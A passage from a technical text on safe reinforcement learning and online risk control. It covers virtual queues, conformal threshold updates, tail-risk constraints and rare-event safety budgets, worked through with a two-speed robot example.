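Better information usually takes some resource, such as energy, time or bandwidth. Suppose the robot with the half-blind sensor can take a second reading on the same step, with an independent error. Two readings miss only a quarter of cluttered steps, and the best reward rises from 0.786 to 0.916. A third reading would add nothing, because even with a perfect sensor the robot's best policy goes fast on 30% of cluttered steps, which is more than two readings miss. The robot needs the second reading only when the first is "clear", and taking it then is worthwhile if it lowers the reward by less than about 0.14.

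Luo and Pappas found a similar limit in their experiments on remote estimation, where a sensor may transmit on at most a fraction F of steps. They tested two sources with three states each, one changing state on 20% of steps and the other on 80%. When packets arrived immediately and got through with probability 0.4, the best policy transmitted on about 82% of steps even without a constraint, so raising F above that level did not help. When packets took one step to arrive, that level fell to 30%.

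The delay makes the sensor nearly useless for the fast-changing source. By the time a packet arrives, that source is still in the reported state with probability only 0.2 and in each of the other two with probability 0.4, so the reported state is a worse guess than one picked at random. In the simulations, both the best policy and drift-plus-penalty control mostly ignored this source when there was a delay.

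Without a delay, drift-plus-penalty control favored the fast-changing source, whose estimate was more often wrong. The best policy favored the slow source, because a correction there stays valid for five steps on average, versus 1.25 for the fast one. Looking only one step ahead raised drift-plus-penalty control's average error penalty by about 1.07, on a scale where a single error adds 10 or 30. With a one-step delay, there was no visible gap between the two policies.

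Finding the best policy requires a table of every combination of true and estimated states. Two sources have 81 combinations, and ten have about 3.5 billion. Drift-plus-penalty control only compares the sources at each step, so a small loss of this kind may be acceptable. However, a test with two sources can't show how the loss grows as more sources are added.

The sensor also needs the probabilities of state changes and lost packets to predict its errors. Luo and Pappas note that it can use estimates of these probabilities, though performance then falls by an amount that depends on how accurate the estimates are. Inaccurate estimates don't make the sensor exceed its transmission budget, because it can count its own transmissions exactly. But if an agent has a budget for unsafe actions and must rely on a monitor to detect them, the monitor's errors can cause it to exceed that budget.

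## Adjusting caution from observed errors with conformal Lyapunov optimization

An agent can also meet a long-run constraint by slightly adjusting a single threshold, which sets how cautious it is, after each observed error or success. This method, called online conformal risk control, doesn't require weighing risk against reward. Conformal Lyapunov optimization (CLO), a method from 2025, combines it with drift-plus-penalty control.

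### A threshold that moves after every error

Conformal Lyapunov optimization draws on conformal prediction, a forecasting method that uses a model's past errors to turn a single forecast into a set of plausible values. If 90% of past errors were smaller than 5, an interval from 5 below the forecast to 5 above it should contain the true value about 90% of the time. If conditions change so that new cases no longer resemble the old ones, the intervals may miss much more often.

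Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the width respond to the misses. Their interval is wide enough to cover a share 1 − θ of recent errors, and after each forecast they compute

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γ(r − miss(t)),

where r is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and miss(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With their values of r = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers θ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.0005.

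Once θ is below zero, the method returns every possible value, which can't miss, so θ rises again. A single miss lowers θ by less than γ, so θ never falls below −γ. Summing the updates then gives, on every run,

misses in T forecasts ≤ rT + (θ(1) + γ)/γ.

If θ starts at 0.1, there can be at most 21 more misses than the target allows, whatever the data. Over 2,100 trading days, or about eight years, 21 extra misses would still put the miss rate one percentage point above the target.

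Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. A version with a fixed θ failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version kept coverage close to 90% over two-year windows. For their main chart, they picked four stocks on which the fixed version clearly failed, but they report that the adaptive version did well on all 12.

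The guarantee covers the average over all forecasts, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker for that reason. The offline method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) instead fixes one threshold from calibration data and bounds the expected loss on the next case, provided that case resembles the calibration data.

*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) extended the moving threshold from misses to any bounded loss. The method requires the loss to be below the target at the most cautious setting and above it at the least cautious. In one test, a model estimated the distance to every point in a road scene, and the loss was the share of pixels whose true distance fell outside the predicted interval. The intervals covered 80.00% of pixels on average, against a target of 80%, but their average width was 18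 meters. A method can therefore hit its target exactly and still give a driver little useful information.

### Thresholds for actions

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same update directly to decisions. The two-speed robot could go fast whenever its estimated risk is at most θ, and after each step compute

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γ(0.01 − c(t)).

With γ = 0.01, an unsafe action lowers θ by 0.0099 and a safe one raises it by 0.0001. When θ is 0.10 or more, the robot goes fast everywhere and θ falls on average. When θ is just below 0.10, the robot goes fast only on clear steps and θ rises. So θ stays near 0.10, and the robot goes fast on 30% of cluttered steps, the same share as under the best policy. If the robot wrongly estimated the risk in clutter as 0.05, θ would stay near 0.05 and the robot would behave the same way.

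To compare θ with a virtual queue, define Q(t) = [θ(0) − θ(t)]/γ. The update becomes

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + c(t) − 0.01,

which is a virtual queue without the floor at zero. The threshold is this queue with its sign reversed, multiplied by γ and shifted by the starting value. It has a fixed limit because the robot always goes slow when θ is below 0.005. If θ starts at 0.10, the total cost can never exceed the budget by more than 10.5 unsafe actions.

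Without a floor, the robot can save up unused budget. A thousand safe steps in a row raise θ by 0.1, and the robot can then take about ten more unsafe actions before it slows down in clutter. An ordinary virtual queue has a floor, so it would not have counted most of those safe steps.

The threshold also doesn't depend on reward. Suppose that going fast on a clear step gained only 0.01 instead of 0.6. Going fast would then gain 2 units of reward per unsafe action on clear steps, compared with 6 in clutter. Drift-plus-penalty control would use the whole budget in clutter and gain 0.060 per step over always going slow. The threshold rule would still go fast on every clear step first, because the risk there is lower, and would gain only 0.044 per step.

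Lekeufack and colleagues require only that the most cautious setting bring the average loss within the target over some fixed number of steps, not immediately, since a moving robot may need several steps to get out of someone's way. They point out that an agent may have no such setting, whereas a forecaster can always return every possible value.

The method was tested on a simulated robot crossing a space among recorded pedestrians. The threshold controlled how strongly the robot avoided people, and the aim was to keep its average distance from the nearest person at two meters or more. The robot crossed faster than one that used conformal prediction sets, but it collided with people when the step size was too small. A robot that meets the target may still collide with someone, because long stretches far from everyone can offset a moment of contact in the average.

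### Frames of several steps

CLO applies these thresholds to networks in which small devices collect images. A device can analyze an image itself or use energy to send it to a server with a larger neural network. In the experiments, the networks marked the pixels that belong to cars. The loss that r limits is the false-negative rate, the share of car pixels that the network misses. Each device has its own θ. Lowering θ makes the networks mark more pixels as car, so they miss fewer car pixels but mislabel more background.

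CLO divides time into frames of S steps and keeps every θ fixed within a frame. At each step, drift-plus-penalty control chooses what to send, at what power, and where to process it. It weighs V times the energy and the wrongly marked background against the queues of waiting images. At the end of the frame, each device with at least one processed image updates its threshold:

θ ← θ + γ(r − observed average loss in the frame).

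So the queues in CLO hold images, and the limit on missed car pixels has no queue of its own.

The controller chooses where to send each image based partly on how much background each network is predicted to wrongly mark as car. Small neural networks make these predictions, using roughly 2% to 15% as much computation as the networks whose errors they predict. Poor predictions can increase energy use or reduce precision, but they don't weaken the limit on missed car pixels, because the threshold update uses only observed losses.

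Summing the update over F frames and rearranging gives

average loss = r + [θ(0) − θ(F)]/(γF).

At a threshold of zero or below, the networks mark every pixel as car and miss none, so θ can't fall below −γ. Therefore

average loss ≤ r + [θ(0) + γ]/(γF).

With r = 0.15, γ = 0.1, a starting threshold of 0.5 and 1,000 frames, this is 0.15 + 0.6/100 = 0.156.

CLO's published bound has 1 + γ − θ(0) where the bound here has θ(0) + γ. The published form would be right for the update of Feldman and colleagues, where a larger θ means more caution, but CLO's update has the opposite sign. The two bounds agree when the starting threshold θ(0) is 0.5, the value used in the multi-hop experiment. At 0.9, the published formula gives 0.152 instead of the correct 0.160.

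### How long a frame should be

For a fixed number of steps, longer frames mean fewer updates. Over 10,000 steps, lengthening the frames from ten steps to 100 raises the limit from the 0.156 above to 0.21.

Longer frames help the drift-plus-penalty half of the method. The cost bound treats each frame separately, and images left waiting from the previous frame add a term of order 1/(VS). The proof assumes only that the expected squared queue lengths are finite at the start of each frame. For the extra term to shrink as 1/S, they must also stay bounded across frames.

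The cost bound compares CLO with the best way of running the network at the thresholds CLO used in each frame, so it doesn't show that those thresholds were a good choice. It also assumes that image arrivals, channel conditions and tasks are independent and identically distributed across steps, an assumption that the bound on missed car pixels doesn't require.

### Finding cars in street scenes

The CLO experiments used images from Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, and a target false-negative rate of 0.15. In a network with several hops between three devices and the largest server, the false-negative rate stayed within the bound in every run shown. Larger frames gave higher precision over the 10,000 steps but took longer to reach the target rate, as the theory predicts. Improving precision took more transmission energy because it meant sending images to more distant servers with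 larger neural networks.

A second experiment compared CLO with ordinary Lyapunov optimization, which handled the limit on missed pixels with virtual queues. Three devices shared one server, and the rate at which new images arrived could change every 100 steps. Ordinary Lyapunov optimization achieved higher precision for the same energy, but over 50 runs it often exceeded CLO's bound on the false-negative rate, and more often as the bound tightened over time.

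The developers describe the lost precision as a tradeoff for a deterministic guarantee. Some of the gap may be because the other method missed more car pixels, since marking fewer pixels as car raises precision. CLO also gave each device its own threshold, while the other method picked one of nine values for all devices at every step to keep the computation manageable.

The queue inequality also holds on every run, so the experiment doesn't show that virtual queues can guarantee only expected averages. But with V = 100, the queue may grow large before it has much effect, and the possible excess grows with it. CLO's step size of 0.5 and starting threshold of 0.5 limit its total excess to 2, the equivalent of missing every car pixel for two frames. A ceiling on the virtual queue would also give a fixed limit.

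### On every run, but only on average

CLO's developers call its reliability "deterministic" and "worst-case". These terms are accurate for the average loss over frames, which stays within the bound for any sequence of images, but they don't apply to a single decision. A network that missed every car in three of every 20 frames and none in the rest would keep meeting the target of 0.15.

The average also gives each frame equal weight, however many images it contains. In the second experiment, a device collected about four images per ten-step frame when arrivals were slow and eight when they were fast. If the networks missed 5% of car pixels in slow frames and 25% in fast ones, and slow and fast frames were equally common, the average would be 15% over frames but 18% over images.

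Marking every pixel as car gives a false-negative rate of zero, so CLO always has a safe setting by this measure. A car that acted on such an image would detect obstacles everywhere and could not move. For a robot, the equivalent is to always go slow, which works only if going slow is safe enough. If going slow caused unsafe actions on 2% of steps, θ would keep falling and the robot would still exceed its 1% budget.

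CLO also has to observe the loss, and counting missed car pixels requires labels that show where the cars were. These labels come with Cityscapes but not with footage from a street camera. If the observed losses are too low on average, the true average can exceed the target by the same amount, as with the biased records in the last section.

### Late and missing feedback

*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) allows for losses that arrive late, such as the outcome of a medical decision. If the agent eventually receives all of them, the average loss still approaches the target on every run. With scores between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound on the gap between the average loss and the target after 10,000 rounds is 0.0011 without delay and 0.0061 with delays of up to 50 rounds.

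A hospital can follow only so many patients at once, so some outcomes never reach the agent. Wang and Simeone's method chooses at random which cases to follow and for how long, and gives more weight to the feedback it receives to make up for the feedback it misses. If it can follow K cases at a time, the gap shrinks in proportion to (D/T)^(K/(K+1)), where D is the longest delay and T is the number of rounds. With D = 100 and T = 1,000,000, this factor is 0.01 for K = 1 and 0.001 for K = 3, ignoring constants. The guarantee now covers only the expected average, because an unlucky choice of cases can leave many errors unobserved.

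A similar correction works when feedback arrives immediately but only some of the time. In *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025), the update is inversely proportional to the probability of receiving feedback. If a reviewer checks a random tenth of the robot's steps, each checked step moves θ ten times as far. This requires knowing how likely each step is to be checked. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, prove that the error rate on unchecked cases can't be determined from the data without some assumption about the feedback.

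### Stricter limits

Other work limits the risk of an agent's next decision. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adjusts the probability of each action, since many losses have no adjustable threshold of their own. According to *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026), that method keeps the expected loss in the next round within the target if it weights past data exactly. The later paper's method is meant to keep the risk within the target with high probability in every round, even though each new policy changes the data the agent collects.

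*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) keeps the share of errors so far within the target after every prediction, starting with the first. At a target of 10%, the first nine predictions must include every possible value, because one miss among them would break the limit.

Liu proves that this strictness forces even a forecaster that knows all the probabilities to widen its predictions after random runs of errors. The extra width can be small. In a simulated example with a 10% target and 16,380 predictions, the method with the lowest peak in expected extra length added at most about 5.7 units to the total interval length at any point, compared with about 14,400 units without the strict limit.

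On California housing data, adaptive conformal inference exceeded the strict error limit in every run, by up to 12 errors. Liu then added a guard that returns every possible value whenever another error could exceed the limit. The guard prevented all violations and made the intervals 2.9% longer on average with one prediction model and 4.1% longer with another.

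## What the guarantees say about rare unsafe actions

A limit that holds after every single prediction is at one end of a range of guarantees. At the other end is a long-run average, which no finite number of early mistakes can change. Most of the methods in the earlier sections fall somewhere between, and each gives a different answer to a designer who asks how many unsafe actions to expect in 1,000 steps. The table gives the answers for the two-speed robot with V = 1, a budget of ten and an empty queue at the start, from the weakest guarantee to the strongest:

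| Guarantee | Unsafe actions in the first 1,000 steps | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, on almost every run | No limit | Drift-plus-penalty control | Bounded drift and bounded squared changes in the queue |
| Expected count | About 16 on average | Any stable virtual queue | Expected queue grows more slowly than time |
| Count with high probability | At most 19 on about 99% of runs | Drift-plus-penalty control | Slack and independent steps |
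| Total on every run | At most 10 | Action mask, or remaining budget in the state | An action that is never unsafe, and a known maximum cost for every action |
| Count in every window, on every run | At most 131 | Virtual queue with an upper limit | An action that is never unsafe |

The numbers don't fall steadily down the table, because the last guarantee holds even if the robot's risk estimates are wrong. The bound on the expected count is weak because it only limits the average over runs. An average of 16 allows 160 unsafe actions on one run in ten if the other nine have none. The bounds for Triple-Q and for policies trained with Lagrange multipliers have the same weakness, since they limit the policies' expected costs, not the number of accidents.

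An expected average and the average on a single run often agree. Neely points out that if a nonnegative cost has the same long-run average on almost every run, that average can't exceed the bound on the expected average. This applies to systems that keep returning to the same states, such as the robot, whose queue takes only multiples of 0.01. Many virtual queues can take uncountably many values, and for those the proof needs the moment conditions described earlier.

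With slack, the limit also follows from the high-probability bound. In their 2015 analysis of drift-plus-penalty control, Wei and colleagues show that the probability of the queue exceeding any fixed fraction of T at step T shrinks exponentially as T grows. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the queue exceeds any given fraction only finitely many times, and the queue divided by T goes to zero.

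### A limit for every window

Summing the queue update over any n steps, starting at step s, gives

unsafe actions ≤ εn + Z(s+n) − Z(s) ≤ εn + Zmax,

where Zmax is the highest value the queue can reach. The robot always goes slow above 120V, and slow steps are never unsafe, so with V = 1 its queue can't exceed 121. Any 1,000 steps therefore contain at most 10 + 121 = 131 unsafe actions.

The robot never comes near this limit when its risk estimates are correct, but the limit becomes relevant when the world changes. Suppose clear steps suddenly become as dangerous as cluttered ones, but the robot's risk estimates stay the same. It keeps going fast on clear steps and takes about 80 unsafe actions in the next 1,000 steps. After about 1,600 steps its queue reaches 120, and from then on it goes slowly often enough to bring its rate of unsafe actions back to 1%.

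The designer can lower this limit to 20 by adding the earlier ceiling, which makes the robot go slow whenever its queue is above 9.01. The queue is that high on fewer than 1% of steps, so the extra rule reduces reward by at most about 0.003 per step.

A limit on the total since the start doesn't always limit the total within each window. The conformal threshold of the last section keeps the robot's total within 10.5 of its budget, but the robot can accumulate unused budget and use it all in one stretch. An action mask with a fresh budget of ten unsafe actions for every 1,000 steps allows 20 in a window that overlaps two of these periods.

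### When no action is perfectly safe

Suppose going slow is also unsafe, with probability 0.001. The robot now goes slow everywhere once its queue is above 150V, but bad luck can still push the queue higher, so Zmax no longer exists and we can only bound the probability of a high queue.

The argument needs two conditions, which go back to a 1982 paper by Hajek. Above some level the queue must fall on average, and large jumps must be rare or impossible. Then for a small enough r > 0, the expected value of exp(rZ) shrinks by a fixed factor at each step that starts above that level. It therefore stays below some constant D, and it follows that

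P(Z > c) ≤ D × exp(−rc).

For this robot, each additional unit above 6 makes a queue level about 4.7 times less likely, so the chance of a queue above 20 at any given step is about four in ten billion. Adding these chances over a million steps gives 0.0004. *Upper Bounds on the Runtime of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm* (2017) applies the same kind of sum to Hajek's conditions. So if the queue starts near its long-run level, the robot has at least a 99.9% chance of completing a million steps with no more than 30 unsafe actions in any 1,000. The limit of 30 is much lower than 131, but it depends on the robot's risk estimates being correct.

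*Drift Analysis* (2017) describes the same effect in terms of time. The time a process takes to cross an interval against a constant drift grows exponentially with the interval's length. The robot's queue takes about five million times as long to reach a level ten units higher.

General formulas give much looser bounds than this calculation. The bound of Wei and colleagues uses only the slack, the largest possible change in the queue and the largest possible reward. With a slack of 0.009, it guarantees with 99% probability that the queue is below about 2,760, while the actual figure is about 9.

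### How far a count can stray by chance

If the software records predicted risk instead of outcomes, or the robot simply follows the 30% policy, the number of unsafe actions also varies by luck. Over 10,000 steps the robot expects 100. Azuma's inequality, which Wei and colleagues use in their proof, limits the chance of exceeding the expected count by λ or more after T steps:

P(excess ≥ λ) ≤ exp(−λ²/(2T)).

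At 95% confidence, this allows 245 unsafe actions above the expected 100, an excess rate of about 0.024. The inequality is loose because it considers only how much the count could change in one step, as if every step were a coin toss between safe and unsafe. Freedman's inequality also uses the variance:

P(excess ≥ λ) ≤ exp(−λ²/(2(v + λ/3))).

Here v, the sum of the per-step variances, is about 100, so the allowed excess falls to 26 unsafe actions, or 0.0026 per step. The exact figure for the 30% policy is about 17 unsafe actions.

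The difference between the Azuma and Freedman bounds grows as unsafe actions become rarer. With a budget of one unsafe action per 10,000 steps, Azuma's inequality still allows an excess of 245, while Freedman's allows about four.

A queue that records outcomes reduces this variation, because the robot slows down after a bad stretch and speeds up after a good one. If the queue starts at 6, the count over 10,000 steps differs from 100 only by the change in the queue, so the count is between 97 and 103 on about 99% of runs. Under the 30% policy, the count has a standard deviation of 10 over the same period and 100 over a million steps. The queue's range stays the same however long the run is.

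### Bad episodes

The 30% policy's bad runs are mild because its unsafe actions occur independently. Over 1,000 steps it averages ten unsafe actions, and the worst tenth of its runs average about 16. In many environments, however, unsafe actions come in groups.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested trained policies on simulated tasks in which a robot navigates around hazards. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the worst ten. For five standard algorithms on three tasks, this average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average. On one task, constrained policy optimization had a mean cost of 19, which is within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

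These episodes have such high violation totals because a robot in a bad position often stays there. In the worst ones, violations accumulated over much of the episode. A virtual queue can shorten such an episode only if the robot has a safe action to switch to.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the navigation tasks, including one that adds the remaining budget to the state and two that penalize the worst episodes. None brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget. As the penalties increased, the robots stopped earning reward, and their worst episodes still averaged more than 130. But in simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst tenth within budget while earning high rewards.

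Their explanation is that controlling the worst episodes requires a policy that often produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Nearly all episodes were safe and earned high rewards on the running tasks they examined, but only 7% were safe on one navigation task. This fits the data, but every success was on a running task and every failure was on a navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Most of the results also come from only three training runs.

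Another approach fits a curve to the most costly episodes. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. For many distributions, the amount x by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. Their algorithm fits this curve to episodes that cost more than average, then requires a high quantile of the cost to stay within the budget.

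The curve can be extended beyond any cost observed so far, but the result becomes very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 40% of episodes cost more than 10, with σ = 4:

| Share of episodes above the estimated cost | Estimate with ξ = 0.2 | Estimate with ξ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 56 | 110 |

Gao and colleagues fit the curve to 20 samples when they compare their method with others, and to as few as ten in one test. So few samples can't distinguish these two shapes. To reduce the noise, they add samples from earlier policies, multiplying each cost by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This gives the right mean but the wrong tail. If an episode that costs 100 has become ten times less likely, it should still count as a cost of 100, with a tenth of the weight, but their method counts it as a cost of 10 with full weight.

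In the experiments, the average cost came within the limit early in training and stayed there, usually with rewards close to those of constrained policy optimization. The cost curves show averages, so we can't tell from them how bad the worst episodes were.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses the same theory to train neural networks that hedge financial risk, because few observations contribute to an estimate of extreme risk. Of 10,000 simulated outcomes, for example, only ten are in the worst 0.1%. The trained networks behaved much like ordinary ones in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios.

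### Budgets of one in a million

All feedback methods need unsafe actions to learn from. Suppose the budget is ε = 10⁻⁶, and going fast earns 0.6 more than going slow but is unsafe with probability 10⁻⁵, ten times the budget. The queue stays at zero until the first unsafe action, as it would if going fast were safe. The first unsafe action occurs after 100,000 fast steps on average, and the queue then takes a million safe steps to drain.

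With V = 1, the robot would slow down only once the queue reached 0.6/10⁻⁵ = 60,000, which takes at least 60,000 accidents. To make it react to the first accident, the designer has to reduce V to about 0.00001. The robot then goes fast until it has an accident, then goes slowly for hundreds of thousands of steps. This keeps the long-run rate at one in a million, but the first accident still comes ten times too early on average.

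Checking such a rate takes just as long. To conclude with 95% confidence that it is below 10⁻⁶, a tester needs about three million steps without an accident, or 35 days at one step per second. If one accident occurs, the tester needs 4.7 million steps in total. Even a robot with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing three million steps without an accident.

### Learning from a single accident

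An agent that is not allowed to repeat a mistake can treat the first accident as proof that an action is unsafe. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, start with an agent that chooses among several machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. The agent drops a machine the first time it causes damage. It therefore never drops a safe machine, and each unsafe one causes damage exactly once.

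Exposure is the number of times the agent uses an unsafe machine, whether or not damage occurs. If a machine causes damage with probability p, the agent uses it 1/p times on average before dropping it. If the two-speed robot followed this rule, it would go fast on about 200 clear steps and ten cluttered ones before ruling out going fast in each condition. It would take two unsafe actions in total and earn 0.4 per step after ruling out both.

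If some damage is acceptable, one accident is not enough reason to drop a machine. The agent instead compares how likely the damage so far would be under the permitted risk and under a lower risk. It drops the machine when the record is at least 1/α times as likely under the permitted risk, where α limits the chance of dropping a machine whose risk is at or below the lower level. For a permitted risk of 0.01, a lower level of 0.005 and α = 5%, the formula allows an average of about 1,540 uses before the agent drops an unsafe machine. With α = 50%, this falls to about 360, but the agent may then drop up to half of the machines at or below the lower level. With both risk levels 10,000 times smaller and α = 5%, the average is about 15 million uses.

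When actions have delayed consequences, the agent learns a barrier function, a table that marks each state-action pair as presumed safe or ruled out. The agent rules out a pair if it causes damage or leads to a state in which every action is already ruled out. In the junction example, the first accident rules out the crowd. The next time the robot takes the shortcut, it arrives in a ruled-out state and rules out the shortcut too. That second visit carries another 10% risk, so the robot takes 1.1 unsafe actions on average before it always chooses the long way.

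The warning moves back only one decision at a time, so exposure grows with the lag, the largest number of steps between an unsafe choice and possible damage. For an agent that can try any combination at will, Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of trials until it has found every unsafe one is at most

(lag + 1) × (N/ρ) × log(N + 1),

where N is the number of combinations and ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The table is separate from the reward estimates, and learning it requires fewer samples than learning the best policy, because the agent only has to find out whether damage is possible.

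In a simulation, a robot spent two million episodes learning which moves could lead to a collision with an obstacle or a wall, then learned to reach a goal. It succeeded in all 100 test runs at every stage shown, while an ordinary learner succeeded in 49 after 20,000 episodes and 49 after 50,000. The comparison excludes the collisions in the first two million episodes. Castellano and colleagues state that unsafe events during training are unavoidable without a model.

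### Harm that cannot be undone

When the robot is allowed one unsafe action per 100 steps, 99 safe steps cancel out one unsafe action in the virtual queue. This is reasonable if the harm is a dent or a delay, but not if someone dies. Suppose one in 10,000 of the robot's unsafe actions kills someone. At the allowed rate, the robot causes one death per million steps on average, and the chance of at least one death in a million steps is 63%. If the robot runs forever with any constant, positive risk of killing someone at each step, a death is certain.

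The designer therefore needs to limit the total over the robot's lifetime instead of a rate. Limiting the expected number of deaths to 0.01 keeps the probability of any death to at most 1%. Each fast step in clutter adds 0.00001 to the expected number and each fast step in the clear adds 0.0000005, so the robot can take at most 20,000 fast steps in the clear and must go slow from then on. It has to calculate these amounts in advance, because it can't wait for a death to correct them.

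Control theorists avoid such accounting by requiring that no trajectory from a permitted starting point ever enters an unsafe set. Kushwaha and Biron use this definition in their review. They also describe shields, which replace unsafe actions much as an action mask does, but note that a shield needs some prior information about how the system behaves.

When some unsafe actions do more harm than others, the designer can weight costs by severity. Suppose one unsafe action in 100 causes an injury with a cost of 100, and the rest cause minor damage with a cost of 1. The expected cost of an unsafe action only roughly doubles, but the expected squared cost, which determines the constant B, is about 100 times as large. V must then be about 100 times as large to keep the same bound on lost reward. A single injury also adds 100 to the queue, and it takes 10,000 safe steps to drain that amount.

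The weights also determine how many minor accidents offset one injury. When an injury has 100 times the weight of a minor accident, the robot may cause one more injury if it avoids 100 minor accidents. A separate queue for injuries prevents this trade, but it records so few events that it does little to guide the robot's actions.

### Acting before the first event

A controller can't rely on feedback from events this rare, but it doesn't need to if its risk model is correct. If the model in the one-in-a-million example correctly puts the risk of going fast at 10⁻⁵, the robot can go fast on one step in ten from the beginning and meet its budget without first having an accident. The drift-plus-penalty rule already uses predicted risk to choose actions. The designer only has to start the queue at its long-run level of 60,000V, or update it with predicted risk instead of observed outcomes.

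Using predicted risk in the queue works well when the model is correct, and engineers have models of how brakes fail or how far a robot travels before it stops. But if the true risk is 10⁻⁴, the robot has ten times as many accidents as its budget allows, and the queue won't show the excess because it records only predictions.

Testers can get some evidence about rare events before they happen. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) lists importance sampling and extrapolation as the usual methods. With importance sampling, a tester might simulate people stepping in front of the robot 1,000 times as often as they really do, and count each collision as a thousandth of a collision. The resulting estimate is only as good as the simulator. The paper uses extrapolation to forecast failures from scores that measure how close a model comes to failure on each task, and it fine-tunes the model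 to make the forecasts more accurate.

The queue can also record near misses, which happen more often than collisions. If one near miss in 1,000 becomes a collision, a budget of one collision per million steps becomes a budget of one near miss per 1,000 steps. The robot then gets feedback about 1,000 times as often, and 3,000 steps without a near miss are enough to confirm that it is within this budget. The ratio still has to come from collision data or a model. If one near miss in 100 actually becomes a collision, the robot can meet its near-miss budget exactly and still have ten times as many collisions as allowed.
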